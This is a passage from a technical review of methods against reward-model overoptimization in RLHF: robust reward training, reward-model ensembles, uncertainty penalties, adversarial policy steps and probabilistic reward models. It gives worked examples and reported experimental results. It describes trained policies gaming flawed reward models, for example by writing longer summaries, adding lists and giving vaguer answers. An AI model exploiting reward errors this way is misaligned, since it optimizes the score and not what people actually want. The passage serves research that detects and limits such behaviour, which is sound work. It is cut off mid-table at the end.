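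The benefit depended on the reward model's quality. When Wang and colleagues used a larger reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed similarly. With a weaker one that agreed on 73.6%, overoptimization was more severe and the methods differed more.

### Reweighting parts of a response

Robust optimization can also take the worst case over sections of the policy's responses. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, divide each response into up to eight spans, cutting where the policy gave the next token a probability below 5%. Such tokens often mark the start of a new reasoning step. Their method, DRTO, averages the PPO loss over each span and gives more weight to spans with high losses, using either a KL or a chi-squared set.

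DRTO builds on reinforced token optimization (RTO), which combines the two routes. RTO first trains a policy with DPO, then runs PPO using both that policy's implicit reward for each token and a reward model's score for the whole response. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the chi-squared version of DRTO raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 18.0% to 22.4%, and the KL version raised it to 18.8%. The larger gain is 22 more correct answers, from a single training run. DRTO took 16% to 17% longer to train than RTO.

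The token scores seem to matter as much as the reweighting. When Jin and colleagues applied the same robust losses to plain PPO, accuracy on MATH-500 was 14.2% and 15.8%, compared with 17.0% without them.

Like prompt reweighting, DRTO leaves the learned rewards unchanged. At the start of each update, a token's PPO loss is the negative of its advantage, so the spans the reward model rates lowest have the highest losses. A span that the reward model overrates has a low loss and gets less weight. This weighting may make training on difficult reasoning steps more reliable, but it cannot detect when a highly rated response is bad.

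### Whether smaller score gaps slow policy training

Robust reward training shrinks the differences between scores, and reinforcement learning depends on those differences to tell good responses from bad ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this dependence through reward variance, the variance of the learned scores over responses the policy is likely to produce. The paper proves that policy gradient takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3) to improve the average reward by a fixed amount, where V is the initial reward variance. The bound applies to improving either the true reward or the learned one, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

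Shrinking every reward score by the same factor may not matter much in practice. Multiplying every score by 0.61 cuts the variance to 37% of its original value and raises the bound by 39%, but many training systems rescale rewards to a standard size. Gao and colleagues point out that Adam, the optimizer they used, is also insensitive to the scale of the loss.

Rescaling can remove the protection that robust training provides by shrinking reward gaps. In a GRPO group that contains only A and B, the normalized scores depend on how many copies of each response there are, but not on the gap between their rewards. A robust gap of 0.85 and an ordinary gap of 1.39 therefore produce the same policy update. If the group contains one copy each of A, B and C, with C overrated at 3, robust training lowers A's normalized score from −0.06 to −0.34 and raises C's from 1.25 to 1.36, so the update favors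 the overrated response more than it would after ordinary training.

Rescaling rewards cannot restore distinctions that robust training has removed. In the earlier example, responses D, E and F had true rewards of 2.20, 0.41 and 0, but an unrestricted robust reward model scored D and E equally, 0.36 above F. Under a uniform policy, the robust scores have about 32 times less variance than the true rewards, which makes the bound on training time about three times as long. Rescaling the robust scores to the original variance removes that delay, but with β = 1, the best policy then gives D and E a probability of 47% each and earns an average true reward of 1.22. The best policy for the true rewards would earn 1.77 by giving D a probability of 78%.

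Razin and colleagues tested a more extreme form of this loss. They altered the reward model that served as the true reward so that it separated responses less but ranked them the same way. They put it on the same scale as five reward models trained on different data, then used each to train Pythia-2.8B. The altered model ranked every pair correctly, but its reward variance was 0.11, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. The model with the highest variance, 0.63, correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the initial policy's responses.

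Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy, averaged over the policy's own responses and others, correlated at −0.40, partly because the altered model combined perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. The negative correlation therefore does not mean that accuracy is harmful in general. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

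Like a robust reward model, the altered model reduces the separation between responses. But a robust reward model is not guaranteed to preserve the ranking, and its scores for unfamiliar responses may vary widely. In the running example with C overrated, robust training slightly increases the variance under the uniform policy, from 1.50 to 1.59, because C's score stands out more once A's has fallen. Smaller gaps would therefore slow the policy's progress from B to A without slowing its move to C. Mandal and colleagues' accuracy tests cannot show which effect is larger in a real reward model.

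Slower training can also help if the reward model is unreliable. Razin and colleagues found that the less accurate, high-variance models helped most early on, but with longer training the true reward stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with the more accurate models usually reached a given true reward while moving less far from the initial policy.

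## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties as a worst case over scores

A robust reward model still gives each response a single score, while a reward-model ensemble gives it several. Disagreement among them can reveal that some of the scores are unreliable. Developers must combine the scores into one number before training a policy, and the cautious ways to combine them amount to taking a worst case over the scores.

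### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If K reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, r_K, its combined score can be

- the mean of the K scores,
- the minimum, or
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty.

A single member with a large error can raise the mean enough for the policy to exploit, so the mean is not a cautious rule. The minimum overrates a response only if every member does. The variance rule penalizes disagreement equally whether it comes from an unusually high score or an unusually low one.

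The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead, which grows in proportion to the scores.

### An adversary that pays to lower the score

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules come from one formula. Let p be the distribution of scores for a response. For an ensemble, p puts probability 1/K on each member's score. An imagined adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to lower the average score, but pays a price τ for each unit of KL divergence. The effective reward is

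min over Q of E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p),

where E_Q is the average under Q. Hahami and colleagues write β for this price and set it equal to the policy's KL strength, though they note that the two need not match. They are separate quantities here.

The solution mirrors the derivation of the optimal policy. Define a tilted distribution that favors low scores,

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/τ) / C, with C = E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

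Taking logarithms gives r = −τ log(Q*(r)/p(r)) − τ log C. Substituting this into the adversary's objective turns it into

−τ log C + τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*).

The first term does not depend on Q, and the second is never negative and equals zero only at Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore

−τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

KLDPO uses the same kind of exponential weighting, but to give more weight to comparisons with high losses rather than to ensemble members with low scores.

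As τ grows, the penalty for shifting weight becomes too large for the adversary to do so, and the effective reward approaches the mean. For K members, the effective reward always lies between the minimum score and the minimum plus τ log K, so it approaches the minimum as τ falls to zero and the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score.

If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the formula reduces exactly to the variance rule, the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2τ). For other distributions, the variance rule is an approximation that ignores skewness and heavy tails.

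Tying τ to β would give developers one fewer setting to tune, but it can produce extreme values of λ. In Coste and colleagues' main reinforcement learning experiments, the variance rule worked best with a KL strength of 0.01, which would imply λ = 50. In their best-of-n sampling experiments, λ = 0.5 worked best.

Penalizing uncertainty is a choice. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, τ log E_p[exp(r/τ)], which raises the score when members disagree. With τ = β, the optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by an average of exp(rᵢ/β) over the members, before normalization. This average is the arithmetic mean for the optimistic version, the geometric mean for the ordinary mean score, and the harmonic mean for the pessimistic version. Small values dominate the harmonic mean.

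### A response that one model dislikes

Suppose that five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and all five give a rival response 1.2. The rival's combined score is 1.2 under every rule. The first response's score depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Combined score | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | First |
| Exact formula, τ = 1 | 0.43 | Rival |
| Variance formula, τ = 1 | 0.50 | Rival |
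| Exact formula, τ = 0.3 | −0.52 | Rival |
| Variance formula, τ = 0.3 | −1.60 | Rival |
| Minimum | −1.00 | Rival |

At τ = 1, the adversary puts 83% of the weight on the dissenting model. This lowers the average score to −0.50, and adding the KL penalty of 0.93 gives 0.43. An ambiguity set with a fixed KL radius of 0.93 would give −0.50 instead, because it applies no penalty within the radius. The first response stays ahead of the rival only if τ is above about 4.1.

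At τ = 0.3, the variance formula gives a score lower than that of any of the five models, so no weighted average of their scores could produce it. The formula has no lower bound because a Gaussian distribution has no lowest value. The divisor used to calculate the variance also matters in such a small ensemble. The table follows Hahami and colleagues, who divide the sum of squared deviations by K − 1. Coste and colleagues divide by K, which gives 0.68 at τ = 1 and −1.0 at τ = 0.3.

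The variance formula can also penalize a response for receiving higher scores. If four models score a response 1.2 and the fifth scores it 4.2, every model scores it at least as high as the rival, but at τ = 1 the variance formula gives it 0.9 and ranks the rival higher. The exact formula gives it 1.41 and never ranks a response above one that every model scores higher.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the tails of a distribution. With five members, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. The exact formula cannot fall below the lowest score in the sample, so it is too high on average if the members are a sample from a wider range of plausible scores.

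### Robust loss and robust value

An ensemble does not give the same protection as a robust reward model. Minimizing the robust loss produces one compromise reward function, and the policy then trains on that function as if it were correct. A worst case over scores instead maximizes the robust value:

max over π, min over r in a set of plausible reward functions, of the average reward of π.

This adversary reacts to the policy's outputs, including those that nobody has compared, whereas robust reward training determines its worst-case comparisons before the policy is trained.

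In the running example, suppose that five reward models all learn scores of 1.39 for A and 0 for B, because the data cover that pair well. The data don't determine C's score, and the models give it 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a policy trained on one of the four models that mistakenly score C at 3 would choose C 80% of the time. The ensemble mean reduces this to 64%, the exact formula with τ = 1 to 26%, and the minimum to 7%. All three rules leave the odds of A over B at 4 to 1. By contrast, robust reward training at a radius of 0.1 cut those odds to 2.3 to 1 and raised the probability of C to 86%.

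If C is really worth −1, the exact formula raises the policy's average true reward from −0.58 to 0.57. If C is worth 3 and the dissenting model is wrong, the average falls from 2.62 to 1.59.

### Members that are wrong together

If all five models had given C a score of 3, every rule would have returned 3 and the policy would have chosen C 80% of the time. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error shared by all members moves the ensemble's mean without creating disagreement. The penalty is then zero and can't correct the error.

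The minimum works only if the members do not all overrate the same response. If five members each had an independent 50% chance of overrating C, all five would do so about 3% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would be 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2026 proof by Chen that pairwise correlations between models' errors do not determine how often the whole pool is wrong at once.

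Most ensembles have limited diversity. Coste and colleagues trained every member on the same data and varied only the random seed, which changed the initial scoring layer and the order of the examples. They did not give each member a smaller share of the data because that makes the individual models worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues went further and varied the pretraining seed. Their reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but on two tasks, pairs of models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. When one model picked a response, models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, while those from other runs scored it much lower. Varying the pretraining seed therefore exposes errors that an ordinary ensemble misses, though some errors came from the preference data and remained in every member.

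### Why whole reward functions need a baseline

The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, so each member of an ensemble can score the same prompt's responses at a different level. These differences can change which response the ensemble ranks highest.

In the five-score example, suppose the dissenting model adds 5 to both of its scores. It now gives the first response 4 and the rival 6.2, so the rival still leads by 2.2. But the lowest score for the first response rises from −1 to 2, while the lowest for the rival stays at 1.2. The minimum rule now favors the first response, although the gap between the two responses is unchanged in every model. The variance rule at τ = 1 also switches to the first response, scoring it 2.0 and the rival −0.3. Only the mean rule keeps its ranking, because the constant raises both averages equally.

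Eisenstein and colleagues set the level of the scores during training by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the average of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't need this correction, since the ratings already set the level.

A worst case over whole reward functions has the same problem in a more severe form. If the set allows any constant, the adversary can lower every response's score without limit, and all policies have a robust value of minus infinity. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore subtract a baseline. Their set contains every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. They choose the policy with the highest worst-case value of

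average reward of the policy − average reward of a baseline distribution of responses.

Any constant cancels because both terms use the same reward function. It also cancels in the regret objective of Wang and colleagues, which uses the best policy under each reward function as the baseline.

The choice of baseline affects how often the best policy chooses C. Suppose the comparisons give A a score of 1.39 and B a score of 0, while C's score could be anywhere from −1 to 3. If the baseline is the data, with A and B equally common, C scores −1 in the worst case and the best policy always chooses A. If the baseline is the uniform reference policy, choosing C less than a third of the time is also risky, because C might score 3 and the baseline would then gain more from it than the policy. The best policy then chooses A two thirds of the time and C one third. (Neither calculation includes a KL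 penalty.) A baseline that the data cover therefore leads the policy to avoid unfamiliar responses, while using the reference policy as the baseline leads it to keep their original probability. Zhan and colleagues recommend a baseline drawn from the data.

### One reward model that holds the worst case

Finding the worst reward function for every possible policy is computationally hard. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the fixed set with a price, as Hahami and colleagues do for scores. The adversary may choose any reward function but pays for fitting the comparisons badly. The policy solves

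max over π, min over r, of η · (reward of π − reward of the baseline − β · KL) + comparison loss of r,

where η sets how strongly the adversary pushes down the policy's reward.

Liu and colleagues prove that the maximum and minimum can be swapped if the reward class is regular enough, as with bounded linear rewards. In that case, a single adversarial reward function has an optimal policy that is also the robust policy. A developer can therefore in principle get a robust value from one reward model instead of an ensemble, although real neural networks may not satisfy the regularity condition.

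Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy whose responses the data cover. If the reward class contains the true reward, the trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The bound includes a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 445 at R = 3, so the theorem is more useful for showing how extra data helps than for estimating the size of the error. The theorem also does not guarantee that the trained policy will match one that relies on C, because the data do not cover C.

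Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a reward model in this spirit with a method called PET. They start from an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

1. For each prompt, sample several responses and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower the scores of these responses relative to those from a reference policy.
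3. Keep the loss on the original comparisons low, so that the reward model does not become too pessimistic.

Suppose the policy always picks the top-scoring response, the baseline is half A and half B, and the comparison loss has a weight of 10. The objective lowers C's score from 3 to at most A's score, because no comparison supports C's lead. It also shrinks the gap between A and B from 1.39 to 1.10. On a summarization task, best-of-n sampling with PET beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model.

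PET and robust reward training both produce a single reward model, but only PET uses responses chosen for their high scores.

### Members trained on differently weighted data

An ensemble can also guard against a change in preferences, but only if its members represent different preferences. Models that differ only by random seed all estimate the preferences in the same data set. Training on random subsets of the data adds sampling noise, but the subsets still represent the same population. A developer worried about regional differences could train each member on data weighted toward one region, so that the worst case over members approximates a worst case over preference distributions.

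Suppose three ensemble members are trained on versions of the data in which 70%, 80% and 90% of annotators prefer A to B. Their reward gaps between A and B are 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. For any policy that favors A more than the baseline does, the worst of the three reward functions, each taken as a whole, is the one with a gap of 0.85. With a baseline of half A and half B, a uniform reference policy over the two and β = 1, the robust policy favors A by 7 to 3. Robust reward training at a total-variation radius of 0.1 gives the same odds.

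Taking the minimum separately for each response gives a different result. If each member's two scores sum to zero, A's lowest score is 0.42, from the 70% member, and B's is −1.10, from the 90% member. The resulting gap is 1.52, larger than the 1.39 from ordinary training. A rule intended to be cautious therefore makes the policy more confident, because it combines scores from two members that represent different populations. Protecting against preference shift requires taking both scores from the same member.

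### Mixing the worst case with an ordinary reward

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that a pure worst case is too conservative and depends too heavily on the exact choice of uncertainty set. They maximize

w · (value under a nominal reward) + (1 − w) · (worst-case value),

where the nominal reward is their best single estimate. At w = 1 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at w = 0 it is the pure worst case. In the five-score example, if the nominal model is one of the four that give the first response a 2, its combined score is 3w − 1. The first response beats the rival only if w is above 0.73.

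The mixture is itself a worst case over a smaller set. It is the lowest value an adversary can reach by controlling a share 1 − w of the reward while the nominal model supplies the rest. A developer who chooses w in effect chooses the radius of that smaller set.

Yan and colleagues define the worst case over whole reward functions, but their experiments use the lowest score for each response. The scores come from five heads on one shared network, each trained on a random fifth of the data. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward. The training loss is lowest when every standard deviation is zero, however much annotators disagree, so a small standard deviation may only mean that the head had more training on similar responses.

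The heads learn to reproduce win probabilities from an ordinary reward model trained beforehand. This puts their scores on a common scale and avoids the problem of arbitrary constants, but it passes that model's mistakes on to every head.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO at six values of w. The table shows the average over 15 accuracy benchmarks after 800 steps. The average before training was 62.8%.

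| Weight on the nominal reward (w) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

Every setting with some worst-case reward did better than the nominal reward alone. But the pure worst case came within 0.1 points of the best mixture, which gives little support to the argument that using it alone is too conservative. Mixing helped more after 200 steps, when w = 0.6 averaged 63.6%, compared with 63.1% for the pure worst case. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they only indirectly measure whether the policy exploited errors in the reward model.

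Yan and colleagues also argue that the minimum limits the damage when scores on unfamiliar responses are random. It narrows the range of scores, which brings training closer to a constant reward that would leave the policy unchanged. But the mean narrows the range more. For five independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the minimum 0.67. The reason to prefer the minimum is instead that it helps with errors that some members make and others avoid.

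## What ensembles and penalties achieve and what they cost

In 2023, the first experiments that used reward-model ensembles to limit overoptimization in language models found large benefits. Later experiments found smaller benefits, as well as errors that every ensemble member shared.

### The first test with a gold model

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators.

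The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Scoring responses by the ensemble's minimum or by the variance rule led to no overoptimization, but scoring by the mean led to some when labels were noisy.

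Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with β = 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before the scores became unreliable.

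Disagreement among ensemble members also changed as the theory predicts. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. The penalty kept the policy near responses on which the members agreed. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth member added little.

The experiment flipped labels at random, so it did not test systematic mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers, which every ensemble member might learn.

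### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a dialogue helpfully. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles drawn from one pretraining run with ensembles drawn from five.

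The table shows how often best-of-n sampling beat the initial policy, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. Both ensembles have five members and use the mean score. Sampling used n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Reward models | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 770M | Summaries, 3B | Dialogue, 220M | Dialogue, 770M | Dialogue, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 75.9% | 77.9% |
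| Five, one pretraining run | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| Five, different pretraining runs | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

Building the ensemble from different pretraining runs improved every result, but so did using a larger reward model. Five 770-million-parameter models, which together have slightly more parameters than one 3-billion-parameter model, did about as well as that model on summaries and 1.3 points better on dialogue. Five 220-million-parameter models did worse on both tasks than one 770-million-parameter model. A developer with a fixed amount of memory may therefore gain as much from one larger reward model as from an ensemble.

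Ensembles helped more in reinforcement learning, where the policy moves further from its starting point. On the dialogue task with the smallest reward models and β = 0.1, the evaluator scored the three options similarly, at 1.43, 1.50 and 1.51 in the order of the table. With β = 0.025, the scores fell to −0.35 for a single model, 0.04 for the ensemble from one pretraining run and 1.22 for the ensemble from different runs.

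The choice of combination rule mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. On summarization with 3-billion-parameter models from different pretraining runs, the mean had a win rate of 90.0% and the minimum 88.3%. Much of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors rather than from taking the lowest score.

The evaluator had learned from the same human comparisons, so it could share the smaller models' mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as a judge instead, they found more overoptimization. They also looked for habits that the policies had acquired during training:

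- In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A short, vague summary gives a model fewer chances to be wrong.

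The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, and an uncertainty penalty cannot correct errors that the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, its policy converges to the best policy for the members' average reward, even if that average is biased.

According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had already found in 2022 that disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. They attributed this partly to the similarity of ensemble members fine-tuned from the same language model.

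### Several heads or adapters on one network

A full ensemble stores several copies of a large network that differ only slightly. One design uses less memory by keeping a single network and giving it several scoring layers, called heads.

If the shared network stays fixed, training brings heads with different random starting weights into agreement on features that distinguish the compared responses, but leaves their weights on other features unchanged. In the running example, the heads would then give similar scores to A and B but could give different scores to C if C has features of its own. If the network represents C as a stronger version of A, all the heads give C a similarly high score.

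In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three reward heads together with a shared network of 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Over three random seeds, PPO with this model reached a gold reward similar to that of PPO with three separate reward models. The shared network needed one pass through the preference data, while they trained each separate model for three, so by that count the full ensemble took about nine times as much training.

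LoRA (low-rank adaptation) allows more variety among ensemble members. It freezes the original network and trains small additional matrices, called an adapter, so each member can change the internal representation as well as the final score. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three-member ensembles on Llama-7B. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, policies scored 4.35 with adapters, 4.20 with several heads and 4.16 with separate models. The standard errors were between 0.10 and 0.14, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The paper reports that separate models needed too much memory for PPO, so it is unclear how the policy for that ensemble was trained.

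Adapters can end up too similar, so *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a term to the training loss that encourages its five adapters to differ. The term maximizes the nuclear norm of their stacked matrices, a quantity that tends to be larger when the matrices point in different directions. On Llama2-7B, the ensemble trained 1.25% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

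The diverse ensemble predicted 72.0% of held-out labels, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. Its uncertainty also rose more steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. The policy still overoptimized when trained on the ensemble's mean score. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean prevented this in a summarization experiment with four random seeds. But Zhai and colleagues compared their policies only with ones trained against a single reward model, so the experiment does not show how much less protection adapters give than a full ensemble.

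### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging also starts with several fine-tuned reward models but averages their parameters to produce one model. Alexandre Ramé and others proposed it in 2024 as WARM. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), the approach scores unfamiliar responses more reliably.

The averaged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but it produces a single score, which hides any disagreement among the members. If the members differ only in their linear scoring heads, averaging the weights gives exactly the mean score, so it protects against C no better than the mean rule does. If they also differ in earlier layers, the result only approximates the mean.

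Weight averaging also has trouble using the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, which came from separate pretraining runs. Networks from different runs usually arrange their internal features differently, so averaging their parameters directly tends to produce a poor model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on weight averaging had covered only members from the same pretraining run.

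### Uncertainty from the last layer

A single reward model can also provide an estimate of uncertainty. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how well the training data cover a response's last-layer vector e, which the scoring head turns into a reward. They define

uncertainty = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = κI + the sum of e eᵀ over all responses in the training data.

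Here I is the identity matrix, κ is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the overall scale. The uncertainty is low when many training responses have vectors in the same direction as e.

Suppose the vectors of A, B and C have length 1 and are at right angles, annotators compared A with B 100 times, and κ = 1. The uncertainty is then about 0.1b for A and B, and b for C. With b = 2, subtracting the uncertainty lowers C's mistaken score from 3 to 1 and A's from 1.39 to 1.19. The policy then chooses C 40% of the time instead of 80%.

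The method works less well if C looks like an exaggerated version of A. If C's vector has the same direction as A's but is twice as long, C has a score of 2.77 and an uncertainty of only 0.4, so the penalty lowers its probability from 76% to 72%. The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found may partly be errors of this kind, because human annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and the policy then wrote much longer ones.

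The formula can also underestimate uncertainty about features that two compared responses share. These features cancel in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the comparison provides no evidence about their effect on the reward. But M sums the vectors of individual responses instead of the differences between them, so those features count as well covered.

### An adversarial policy step

Zhang, Ton and colleagues go beyond subtracting this uncertainty from each response. Their method, AdvPO, takes the worst case over all scoring heads within a certain distance of the trained one. It maximizes

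average score of the policy − average score of reference responses − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g) − β · KL,

where g is the average last-layer vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The reference responses serve as the baseline and can come from human writers or the initial policy.

This penalty is less cautious than one applied to each response separately, because unfamiliar features can cancel out across responses. If half of the policy's responses have more of a poorly covered feature than the reference responses and the other half have less of it by the same amount, g is zero in that direction. An error in the feature's weight would raise some scores and lower others equally, so it would not affect the policy's average reward.

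In the main experiments, the policy and reward model were both based on Llama-7B, and the reward model learned from human comparisons. Human annotators and GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
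| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 18.0 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 39.0 |
| Three 3B reward models, penalty per response | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77.0 | 20.0 |
| Five LoRA adapters, penalty per response | 65.5 | 19.0 | 84.0 | 16.0 |
| Last-layer uncertainty, penalty per response | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67.0 | 30.0 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74.0 | 17.0 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but much of its success on summaries came from the reference responses. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full method by 74% to 17%, while PPO with the same references lost to the full method by only 55% to 39%.

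The comparison also does not show that last-layer uncertainty beats a full ensemble. To keep the ensemble's total size close to that of the single 7-billion-parameter model, its members had only 3 billion parameters each, which made each one a weaker reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues measured the uncertainty of three 7-billion-parameter models, but they did not include that ensemble in these policy comparisons. The poor result for adapters is hard to reconcile with the improvement Zhai and colleagues found, although the two studies used different baselines.

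### Predicting a distribution of scores

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains one network with two heads. For each response, one head predicts the mean score μ and the other a spread s. The probability that the first of two responses wins is the average of σ(z), where z is Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². Training tends to reduce the spread when the model ranks a pair correctly and increase it when the ranking is wrong.

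Their uncertainty penalty is not the spread itself. It measures how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using

overlap = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))).

A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with recently sampled responses. The method, called PURM, subtracts ten times this average from the mean score.

Overlap is a questionable measure of unfamiliarity, because an unusually high score overlaps little with the others and so is assigned low uncertainty. If responses A, B and C have mean scores of 1.39, 0 and 3, each with a spread of 1, their average overlaps with the other two are 0.75, 0.56 and 0.52. C, which nobody compared, has the lowest uncertainty, and the penalty increases its lead over A from 1.6 to 3.9. Tripling C's spread raises its uncertainty to 0.67, still below A's. The measure also compares scores across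 prompts, although the level of the scores for each prompt is arbitrary.

PURM nevertheless did well in tests. It assigned higher average uncertainty to mathematics, legal questions and foreign-language text than to ordinary chat, while an ensemble's standard deviation barely differed between them. Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO against reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, the policy's highest win rate against GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and the training step at which it reached that rate.

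| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 82.9% | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, mean | 84.8% | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, minimum | 82.4% | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five models, variance rule | 84.0% | 47.8% | 896 |
| Multi-head model of Yan and colleagues | 81.4% | 40.7% | 832 |
| One model with augmented data | 82.5% | 49.2% | 576 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 54.7% | 960 |

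The ensembles delayed the decline by 40% but hardly changed the highest win rate, which PURM raised by 5.6 points using one model. All the step counts are multiples of 64, which suggests that evaluations took place every 64 steps, so PURM's peak may have come only one evaluation later than the ensembles'. Sun and colleagues report one win rate per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

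### Ensembles as later baselines

Other recent studies also found that ensembles give limited protection against overoptimization. Dai and colleagues tested four-member ensembles with reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, using both the minimum and the variance rule. They report that most of their baselines, including the ensembles, still overoptimized. They attribute this to errors that the members share on unfamiliar responses.

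In the experiments of Wang, Liu and Blanchet, both ensembles reached a lower peak gold reward than plain PPO. However, those runs had no KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues had already found that ensembles alone were not enough in that setting. Researchers proposing new methods also ran all these comparisons, and may have tuned their own methods more carefully than the baselines. Even so, the later results give little reason to expect improvements as large as those Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels.

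### What each method costs

The table compares the resources each method needs. It assumes ensembles of five and reward models with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. A pass is one run of a response through the full network. The adapter row uses Zhai and colleagues' figure of 1.25% additional parameters. The other figures are simple arithmetic, except where noted.

| Method | Reward models to train | Memory for reward models | Passes per sampled response |
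|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 1 | 14 GB | 1 |
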